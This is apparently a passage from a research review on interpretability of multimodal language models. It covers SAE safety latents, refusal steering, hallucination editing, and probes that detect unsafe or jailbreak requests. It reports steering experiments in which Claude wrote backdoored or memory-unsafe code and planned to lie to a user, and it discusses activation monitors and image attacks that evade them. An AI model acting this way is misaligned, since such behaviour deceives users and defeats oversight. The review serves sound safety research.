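Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet related to insecure code, bias, sycophancy, deception and dangerous content. The main text of their paper describes responses to images for two of these latents.

One latent responds to security vulnerabilities in code and to pictures of people bypassing security measures. The other responds to discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system, and to pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders and jewellery with a USB drive inside. It also responds to advertisements for keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types.

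These pictures don't have to contain any code, so the latents seem to represent something broader than programming errors. The backdoor latent might represent secret access in general, or only hidden devices. Some of its activity could also come from written words, especially in the advertisements. Researchers could test this by comparing a hidden camera with one mounted openly on a wall, or the jewellery with an ordinary USB stick, and by removing any lettering from the pictures.

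Templeton and colleagues tested the effects of both latents using text. When they set the vulnerability latent to five times its highest observed activation, Claude wrote code that could overflow its allotted memory. Raising the backdoor latent made Claude write a program with a backdoor and variable names that identified it as one. Images also activate both latents, but Templeton and colleagues don't report whether changing either one affects how Claude answers a question about a picture.

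The main text gives only text examples for the other safety latents, which include latents for gender bias in professions, excessive praise, secrecy and biological weapons. Steering with several of them changed Claude's answers. For example, raising the secrecy latent made Claude plan to lie to the user. These steering results don't show whether a picture would activate any of the latents. The stereotype neurons in CLIP don't show this either, because they are in its image encoder rather than in a language model.

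Batra and colleagues came closer to a causal test by removing latents in PaliGemma 2 that were connected with harmful requests. However, they selected those latents using requests with images, so their experiment doesn't show whether latents chosen from text alone would work.

Deception and sycophancy are also harder to test with pictures than weapons or hidden cameras are, because a photograph can't show Claude deceiving a user. A deception latent that is active on a picture of a card cheat represents deception as the subject of the picture. Templeton and colleagues similarly warn that knowing about lies is different from telling them.

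Testing the model's own behaviour would require requests where the picture gives it a chance to misbehave. For example, a user might upload a clumsy drawing and ask whether it is ready for a gallery. Researchers could check whether the latent for excessive praise is active when Claude flatters the user, and whether lowering it makes the answer more candid. They could do the same for deception, using requests that encourage the model to misdescribe a picture.

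Templeton and colleagues see the responses to images as a reason for optimism, because images are very different from the text they trained the SAEs on. If text-trained latents work on unfamiliar inputs, they might also detect dangers that researchers didn't anticipate. The team cautions that these observations are very preliminary, and two latents can't show how often a safety latent would miss a dangerous picture or respond to a harmless one.

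### Detecting harm without controlling the answer

Even a reliable detector may not give researchers a way to change what the model does. Xiao and colleagues' examples, in which a model identified a firearm and still gave advice about modifying it, suggest that detection is possible without control. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured detection and control separately in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*.

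One study examined implicit toxicity, in which the harm comes from the combination of a picture and a text. The researchers trained classifiers at layer 24 of LlavaGuard, a model built to judge the safety of images, and at layer 24 of Qwen3.5-9B. The classifiers were trained to label requests as benign, explicitly toxic or implicitly toxic.

The LlavaGuard classifier was 91.3% accurate when the researchers split the examples at random. When they held out whole groups of examples, its accuracy fell to 33.4%, about the same as guessing among three labels. The Qwen3.5 classifier was still 88.2% accurate on held-out groups. However, it gave implicit toxicity an average probability of 0.81 for the full requests and 0.82 without the pictures. It was apparently detecting suspicious text, although the label was supposed to depend on both the text and the picture.

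Park and colleagues tried to isolate the combination by computing

$$r=h_{\text{both}}-h_{\text{picture}}-h_{\text{text}}+m$$

where each $h$ is the model's activation for that version of the request and $m$ is the average activation for benign requests. If one coordinate is 5 for the full request, 2 for the picture alone, 1 for the text alone and 1 on average for benign requests, the result is 5 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 3. The large value comes from something that neither part produces alone.

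A LlavaGuard classifier trained on $r$ was 98.4% accurate on the held-out groups. The average probability it assigned to implicit toxicity fell from 0.86 to 0.02 when the researchers removed the pictures. In Qwen3.5, accuracy was only 64.2%, and removing the pictures hardly changed the probability. The formula for $r$ may explain some of the fall in LlavaGuard. If the researchers applied the same formula to the text-only requests, $h_{\text{both}}$ equals $h_{\text{text}}$ and the two cancel out, so the classifier receives no information about the text.

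#### Editing the latents

To test control, Park and colleagues trained an SAE on each model's activations and another classifier on the SAE's latents. In LlavaGuard, deleting 5% of the latents they had selected reduced the classifier's probability of implicit toxicity from 87.3% to zero. This is limited evidence of control, because the latents are the classifier's input, and deleting the ones it relies on will naturally change its result.

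It was harder to lower the toxicity score without changing the labels of benign requests. Clamping a single latent in LlavaGuard lowered the score but made the classifier label benign requests as explicitly toxic. Clamping four to eight latents lowered the score without changing those labels, but clamping many more caused errors again. In Qwen3.5, no number of clamped latents worked, because small edits barely changed the toxicity score and larger ones made the classifier unreliable.

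The researchers then removed the selected directions from LlavaGuard's activations while it generated answers to 200 requests in which a harmless picture and a harmless text can together lead to a harmful answer. The share of harmful answers fell only slightly, from 95.5% to 92.0% (7 fewer answers) according to GPT-5.2 and from 91.0% to 83.5% (15 fewer) according to Claude Sonnet 4.5. LlavaGuard refused none of the 200 requests in a safe comparison set, so the edit did no visible harm.

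Park and colleagues point out that removing directions during generation is a weaker intervention than editing the latents, and that later steps can compensate for a change at one layer. The comparison therefore doesn't measure exactly how much control is lost between the classifier and the answer, but it does show that a large change in an internal score can accompany a small change in behaviour. According to *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), Roy and colleagues reported directions taken from classifiers of hallucination, refusal and multimodal perception that had no effect on behaviour.

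### How to test transfer properly

In a proper test, researchers would fix the direction, layer and strength before measuring anything on the test images. MARS largely meets this condition, because the only images it uses at that stage are the coloured ones. In their early experiments, by contrast, D'Incà and colleagues picked a layer by comparing refusals of safe and unsafe pictures. That choice needs checking on new pictures, preferably from a different source, because a random split of one dataset can hide a drop like the LlavaGuard classifier's, from 91.3% to 33.4%.

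Each harmful picture also needs a safe counterpart that differs in as little else as possible. A picture of someone pointing a gun could be paired with one of the same person pointing a hairdryer, and both should come with the same question. ViSU contains 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images, but D'Incà and colleagues don't explain how closely the paired images match. If the unsafe ones tend to be darker or have a different style, the refusal direction might separate them for that reason. Pictures that contain harmful writing should be tested separately, because models often refuse them more readily than pictures that only show the danger.

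Comparing the text direction with random directions of the same length shows whether the choice of direction matters. One random direction isn't enough. If the text direction were no different from a random one, it would have a larger effect than all of 19 random directions 1 time in 20. A researcher who tests 15 settings and divides the usual 5% threshold by 15 would need 299 random directions per setting to meet the resulting threshold of 1 in 300.

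Random directions can still be a weak control, since most of them have little to do with anything the model represents. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) adds a stricter control while studying a different kind of refusal, where a model declines to answer because the image lacks the necessary evidence. Besides a random direction, the study used one computed after shuffling the labels marking which examples the model refused. The real direction raised refusal by 4.9 to 11.9 points more than these controls did. According to the paper, this shows that the direction can control refusal, but not that the unmodified model uses it.

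Researchers could test why MARS works by replacing the refusal direction with a random one in each of its two roles separately. If only the direction used to select pictures is random, the model should refuse similar shares of safe and unsafe pictures. If only the direction used to push the model toward refusal is random, the model should rarely refuse. Any other result would mean that MARS works for a different reason than its designers suggest.

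The main measure should be the change in behaviour on harmful pictures beyond any change on safe ones:

$$T=(R_{\text{harmful}}-R'_{\text{harmful}})-(R_{\text{safe}}-R'_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $R$ is the refusal rate with the text direction and $R'$ is the average rate with the random directions. Suppose the model refuses 70% of harmful pictures and 5% of safe ones with the text direction, and 20% and 2% with random directions. Then $T$ is 50 − 3 = 47 points. A method that makes the model refuse everything would score 80 − 98 = −18. Researchers should also judge whole responses instead of searching for refusal phrases, and test models on ordinary tasks with images, where the damage to Qwen3.5 appeared.

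The same design works for a latent. Researchers would check that it is more active on harmful pictures than on their safe counterparts. They would then adjust it and see whether the model's answers about those pictures change more than when they adjust random latents by the same amount.

A direction computed from harmful and safe pictures, tested on the same held-out images, would also be a useful comparison. CLIP can represent one concept in different directions for images and text, and a language model might do the same with danger. If the picture direction had a $T$ of 60 points and the text direction had 47, the text direction would have 78% of the picture direction's effect. If the text direction had only 10, it would transfer weakly, even if it beat every random direction.

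## How these methods compare with simpler ones in practice

Knowing a model's internal features is useful in practice if it gives a better result than prompting, a linear classifier, fine-tuning or an output filter would with the same resources. Simpler methods have sometimes worked better. Blurring text in pictures protected CLIP from typographic attacks better than switching off attention heads did, and most of Batra and colleagues' gain in spatial reasoning came from directions they computed without an SAE. Researchers have compared more alternatives on two other tasks, stopping a model from describing objects that aren't in the picture and detecting unsafe requests.

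### Erasing invented objects from image tokens

Multimodal language models often mention objects that a picture doesn't contain, a mistake known as object hallucination. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, reduced it in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, another open model, by editing the image tokens. They first used the logit lens to estimate how strongly the image tokens suggest an object $o$:

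$$c_o=\max_{l,i}\ \mathrm{softmax}(W_{\text{out}}\,h_{l,i})_o$$

Here $h_{l,i}$ is the vector of image token $i$ at layer $l$. If this internal confidence is below a threshold (0.1 for LLaVA), the method treats the object as invented. It then takes a vector $t$ for the object's name from one of the language model's layers. Every image token $k$ that has a positive dot product with $t$ becomes

$$k-\alpha\,\frac{k\cdot t}{\|t\|^2}\,t$$

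With $\alpha=1$, this removes the part of $k$ that lies along $t$. Larger values reverse the direction of that part. If $k=(3,1)$ and $t=(2,0)$, the result is $(0,1)$ for $\alpha=1$ but $(-7.5,1)$ for $\alpha=3.5$, the strength Jiang and colleagues used for LLaVA. The model then writes its caption from the edited tokens.

In one test, Jiang and colleagues used human annotations to identify objects that LLaVA had invented, then tried to remove them one at a time by editing the image tokens at layer 19 along each object's text direction. This removed 86.0% of the invented objects from LLaVA's captions, but only 6.9% of real objects. Text directions can therefore have some effect on image tokens in an ordinary LLaVA. Kravets and colleagues had little success with such edits unless they trained the projector to fit text SAEs, but they edited only the first few layers. Jiang and colleagues' edits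 rarely removed real objects, though, and invented objects may have so little support in the image tokens that almost any edit of this size would remove many of them. Comparing these edits with edits along random directions would test this.

The full method has to find the invented objects itself. The table counts the invented objects in captions for 500 COCO photographs. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, nucleus sampling draws at random from the most probable ones, and beam search extends several candidate texts in parallel. OPERA penalises attention patterns that tend to precede invented phrases.

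| Method | InstructBLIP | LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 564 | 583 |
| Nucleus sampling | 508 | 618 |
| Greedy decoding | 512 | 532 |
| OPERA | 472 | 462 |
| Editing image tokens | 419 | 444 |

Jiang and colleagues report reductions of 25.7% and 23.8% relative to beam search. The reductions are 18% and 17% relative to greedy decoding, and 11% and 4% relative to OPERA. On LLaVA, the gap with OPERA is 18 objects in 500 captions, which could be due to chance.

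Confidence scores read from the image tokens separated real objects from invented ones better than the model's output probability for the object's name did, raising average precision by 22% in LLaVA and 47% in InstructBLIP. Correcting the captions, however, may not require editing activations, because an output filter could use the same scores to delete doubtful objects from the finished caption.

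### How strong are the rival decoding methods?

The most common rival is contrastive decoding, which runs the model twice, once normally and once with something spoiled, such as noise added to the picture. If $z$ and $z^*$ are a word's scores in the normal and spoiled runs, its new score is

$$(1+\alpha)\,z-\alpha\,z^*$$

The formula lowers the score of any word the model would produce even without a clear view of the picture, because such a word is probably a guess.

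Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that contrastive decoding doesn't reduce hallucination. They examined results on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a picture. Half the correct answers are "yes", but on one set of photographs LLaVA answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time. VCD, a contrastive decoding method, raised that share to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, where LLaVA answered "yes" too often, VCD raised the share further, from 54.0% to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Telling the model to answer "yes" whenever possible produced gains similar to those of contrastive decoding.

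Contrastive methods also discard any word whose probability is below some fraction $\beta$ of the most probable word's. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, LLaVA gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. If $\beta$ is above about 0.1, only "no" remains, so random sampling becomes greedy decoding. Studies that compare contrastive decoding with ordinary sampling therefore attribute the benefit of greedy decoding to the contrastive method.

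Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, found the same problem in captions. Greedy decoding accounted for most of the improvement reported for three contrastive methods, and replacing the contrastive term with random noise left the scores unchanged or better. VCD is meant to push harder against wrong answers than right ones, but on POPE questions that LLaVA answered "yes", it did so in only 52.3% of pairs, where chance is 50%. A linear classifier could tell from the activations at layer 8 whether the object was present, so the model had the information needed to correct its answer, but contrastive decoding didn't use it.

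Beating contrastive decoding is therefore weak evidence that an editing method works. Greedy decoding is a better baseline and needs no extra computation. According to *ClearSight* (2025), visual contrastive decoding (VCD) doubles the computation, and it lowered LLaVA's performance by 5% on the question-answering test ScienceQA and by 45% on the captioning test NoCaps.

### Newer edits compared with training

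Suo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-aware intermediate representation edit in large vision-language models*, edit the activations of text tokens instead of image tokens. Their method, HIRE, trains a small network on pairs of activations from the same text with an intact picture and a noisy one. The network learns to move an activation towards its intact-picture version, and a second small network decides which tokens need this. These are their results for long captions from LLaVA-1.5:

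| Method | Type | Captions with an invented object | Share of mentioned objects that are invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.3% | 16.8% |
| VCD | decoding | 46.8% | 13.2% |
| OPERA | decoding | 45.2% | 12.7% |
| Jiang and colleagues | editing | 42.0% | 12.2% |
| Octopus | decoding | 39.2% | 11.1% |
| VTI | steering | 35.8% | 11.1% |
| HIRE | editing | 30.2% | 9.7% |

HIRE adds about 15% to the computation, whereas VCD doubles it. But Suo and colleagues took some of the other methods' results from earlier papers, whose settings may differ. They also used COCO photographs and the measure in the last column to train the network that selects tokens, then tested HIRE with the same measure on other COCO photographs. On AMBER, a separate benchmark, HIRE reduced the share of captions with hallucinations from 31.0% to 20.4%, while the captions covered more of the real objects (49.9%, up from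 44.5%).

The comparison with training methods is much closer. When Suo and colleagues limited captions to 64 tokens, 15.2% of captions contained an invented object with HIRE and 13.5% with a method that uses preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. On POPE, HIRE was 87.3% accurate, a training method called HACL was 87.7% accurate, and the unmodified model was 82.0% accurate. So the claim that HIRE consistently outperforms existing approaches doesn't hold for training methods. But HIRE leaves the model's weights unchanged and requires training only two small networks, on 2,000 and 8,000 examples.

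Training can also have side effects. In an example from *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (2025), a model with preference training gave a wrong answer, began questioning itself and switched to Japanese. HIRE lowered LLaVA's score on SEED-Bench, a general test, only from 64.3 to 63.8. However, HIRE learns its edits from examples and never identifies which object is wrong, so its success is weaker evidence about the value of understanding features than Jiang and colleagues' results are.

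Limiting captions to 64 tokens, an even simpler intervention, did better than every method in the table. It cut the share of captions with an invented object from 51.3% to 20.4% without any editing. This doesn't help someone who needs a long description, but it shows how much shorter captions improve the score.

In *REVIS*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) report about 19% less hallucination than the best existing methods. Without any training, they isolate the visual part of the activations and strengthen it only at the depth where the model suppresses it. The 19% reduction is more impressive if those existing methods beat greedy decoding.

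### Detecting unsafe requests

*HiddenDetect* (2025) proposes monitoring a multimodal model's activations to flag unsafe requests before the model writes anything. Unsafe requests produced distinctive activations with and without images, but the signal appeared in later layers when the request included an image, especially one designed to attack the model. A detector that reads a layer chosen using only text might therefore miss unsafe requests that include images. Ordinary classifiers can miss them too. Zou and colleagues trained one on text, and it labelled most unsafe requests with images as safe.

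A detector's false-alarm rate matters as much as the share of unsafe requests it catches. With MARS, Qwen3-VL refuses 78.5% of unsafe pictures and 2.2% of safe ones. If a detector flagged pictures at those rates and 1 picture in 1,000 was unsafe, it would flag about 0.8 unsafe pictures and 22 safe ones per 1,000, so about 97% of its alarms would be false. A fair comparison would set every detector to the same false-alarm rate, then measure how many unsafe requests each one catches. It should include a separate safety classifier that receives the picture and the text, since such a classifier needs no access to the model's activations.

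### SAE latents against simple probes on text

The most careful comparisons so far use text. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results from a project on detecting harmful intent. Using Gemma 2 9B, they compared linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a model's activations, with probes trained on only a few SAE latents. The test requests used different jailbreaks (wording meant to get around refusals) from the training requests. Some test requests were harmless but looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a harmful instruction in capital letters.

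The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on these new requests, meaning it scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time. No single SAE latent could fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had lost relevant information.

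Smith and colleagues chose this task because they expected SAEs to do well on it. They thought a probe with a few meaningful latents would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. Afterwards, they were less sure that even a perfect SAE should do better, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. They gave SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as one of their tools. The result is still encouraging for monitoring activations, because the linear probe uses them too, and Smith and colleagues expect such probes to be useful for monitoring frontier models with little compute.

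Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader test on 113 text datasets. For each dataset, they trained a classifier, or SAE probe, on up to 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to five standard methods improved results when the method for each dataset was chosen by its performance on validation data. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were the best choice on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding them slightly lowered average performance on the test data. Adding them did not improve average performance when examples were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, and SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data.

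The results for SAE probes depended heavily on the strength of the baseline. SAE probes that read only the last token of a text beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use every token, the figure rose to 19.6%, but fell to 8.7% once a baseline could use every token too. According to *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared after the researchers worked hard on the alternative.

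A latent for "living room" identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. Since a latent can fail to transfer between languages, we can't assume that it will transfer from text to photographs.

### Discovery instead of classification

In response, *Position* (2025) argues that SAEs are most useful when the concept is unknown, for example when an auditor wants to find out what biases a model's answers. It argues that classification and steering are the wrong tests for SAEs because in both, researchers already know which concept they want.

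Smith and colleagues' own work supports this. While inspecting latents that separated harmful from harmless requests, they found one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have told the two apart by detecting question marks. They corrected the data, which probably also improved the linear probes.

Simple methods can make similar discoveries. Kantamneni and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent to find that the AI-written texts in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They could reach the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and checking what activated it most. The SAE was more convenient because its latents already had labels. An SAE can also separate patterns that a single probe would mix together.

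Some studies do find an advantage for SAEs in classification. For instance, Gallifant and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAE probes beat their baselines on safety-related datasets. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), this need not contradict the negative results, because the studies chose features, combined tokens and built baselines differently. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that Gallifant's baseline used only one token.

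### The same comparison on images

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) tested SAE features in image encoders, LLaVA and image generators, including how well they generalise to unfamiliar kinds of image. It found the features valid and interpretable. Researchers would also need the score of a linear probe on the same activations to know whether an SAE is worth training. The closest result to this comparison comes from Chen and colleagues, who classified small photographs and found that latents from LLaVA did slightly worse than the image encoder alone.

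There is also little evidence that SAEs beat random baselines by more on images than on text. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on four layers of CLIP and compared them with SAEs that had random weights. They looked at images that activated the rarer latents in each. Some trained latents represented clearer concepts at layers 3 and 9, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

The argument for using SAEs for discovery may be stronger for images than for text, because people have fewer words for visual patterns and are less likely to have a labelled dataset for them. A good test would be to hide a spurious pattern in a set of photographs, such as a slight blur on every picture in one category. One group of researchers could look for it with an SAE, and another with an ordinary probe and the images that activate it most strongly.

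### Should researchers move on to new modalities?

Some researchers object to extending interpretability to images and other inputs before it has proved useful on text. They think the main difficulty is showing any practical benefit, and that changing the input doesn't solve this. They agree that researchers should check whether images cause extra problems, but don't consider this urgent.

Others think it would be easier to find insights by studying images and then apply them to text. Image generators can do impressive things with far fewer parameters than language models, so there is less to explain. Researchers can also construct inputs for which they know the ideal output. For example, a 3D scene determines exactly how a picture from any angle should look, whereas nobody knows the ideal probabilities for the next word in a sentence. Because many visual patterns have no name, researchers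 would also have to learn to study concepts that don't match familiar words, and language models probably have such concepts too.

These advantages apply mainly to small image models. LLaVA-1.5 contains a whole language model, so it is no easier to explain than a text-only model of the same size. Photographs also have no single correct description. Constructed scenes would still help because researchers would know exactly which objects each picture contains.

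The objection to extending methods from text to images is strongest for SAEs, which have yet to show a consistent advantage over simpler methods on text. It is weaker for linear probes, which already work well on text and take little compute to try on images. Even a method that works on text may not work on images. For example, SAEs trained on text reconstruct early image tokens poorly.

Four results together would be good evidence that a method is ready for images:

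- The researchers state a prediction in advance, including which answers should change and which should stay the same.
- The method beats a strong baseline that received as much tuning. For invented objects, the baselines should include greedy decoding, a prompt to mention only clearly visible objects, and a filter on the finished caption. For unsafe requests, they should include a linear probe and a separate safety classifier.
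- It works on a held-out model. Jiang and colleagues edited layer 19 in LLaVA but layer 1 in InstructBLIP, so the rule for choosing the layer has to carry over, not the layer itself. Suo and colleagues tested HIRE on the same two models, both from 2023, and a newer model would be a better test.
- The researchers measure a benefit that matters to users, along with its cost. They might report invented objects in captions of equal length that mention as many real objects, or the share of unsafe requests caught when only 1 safe request in 1,000 sets off an alarm.
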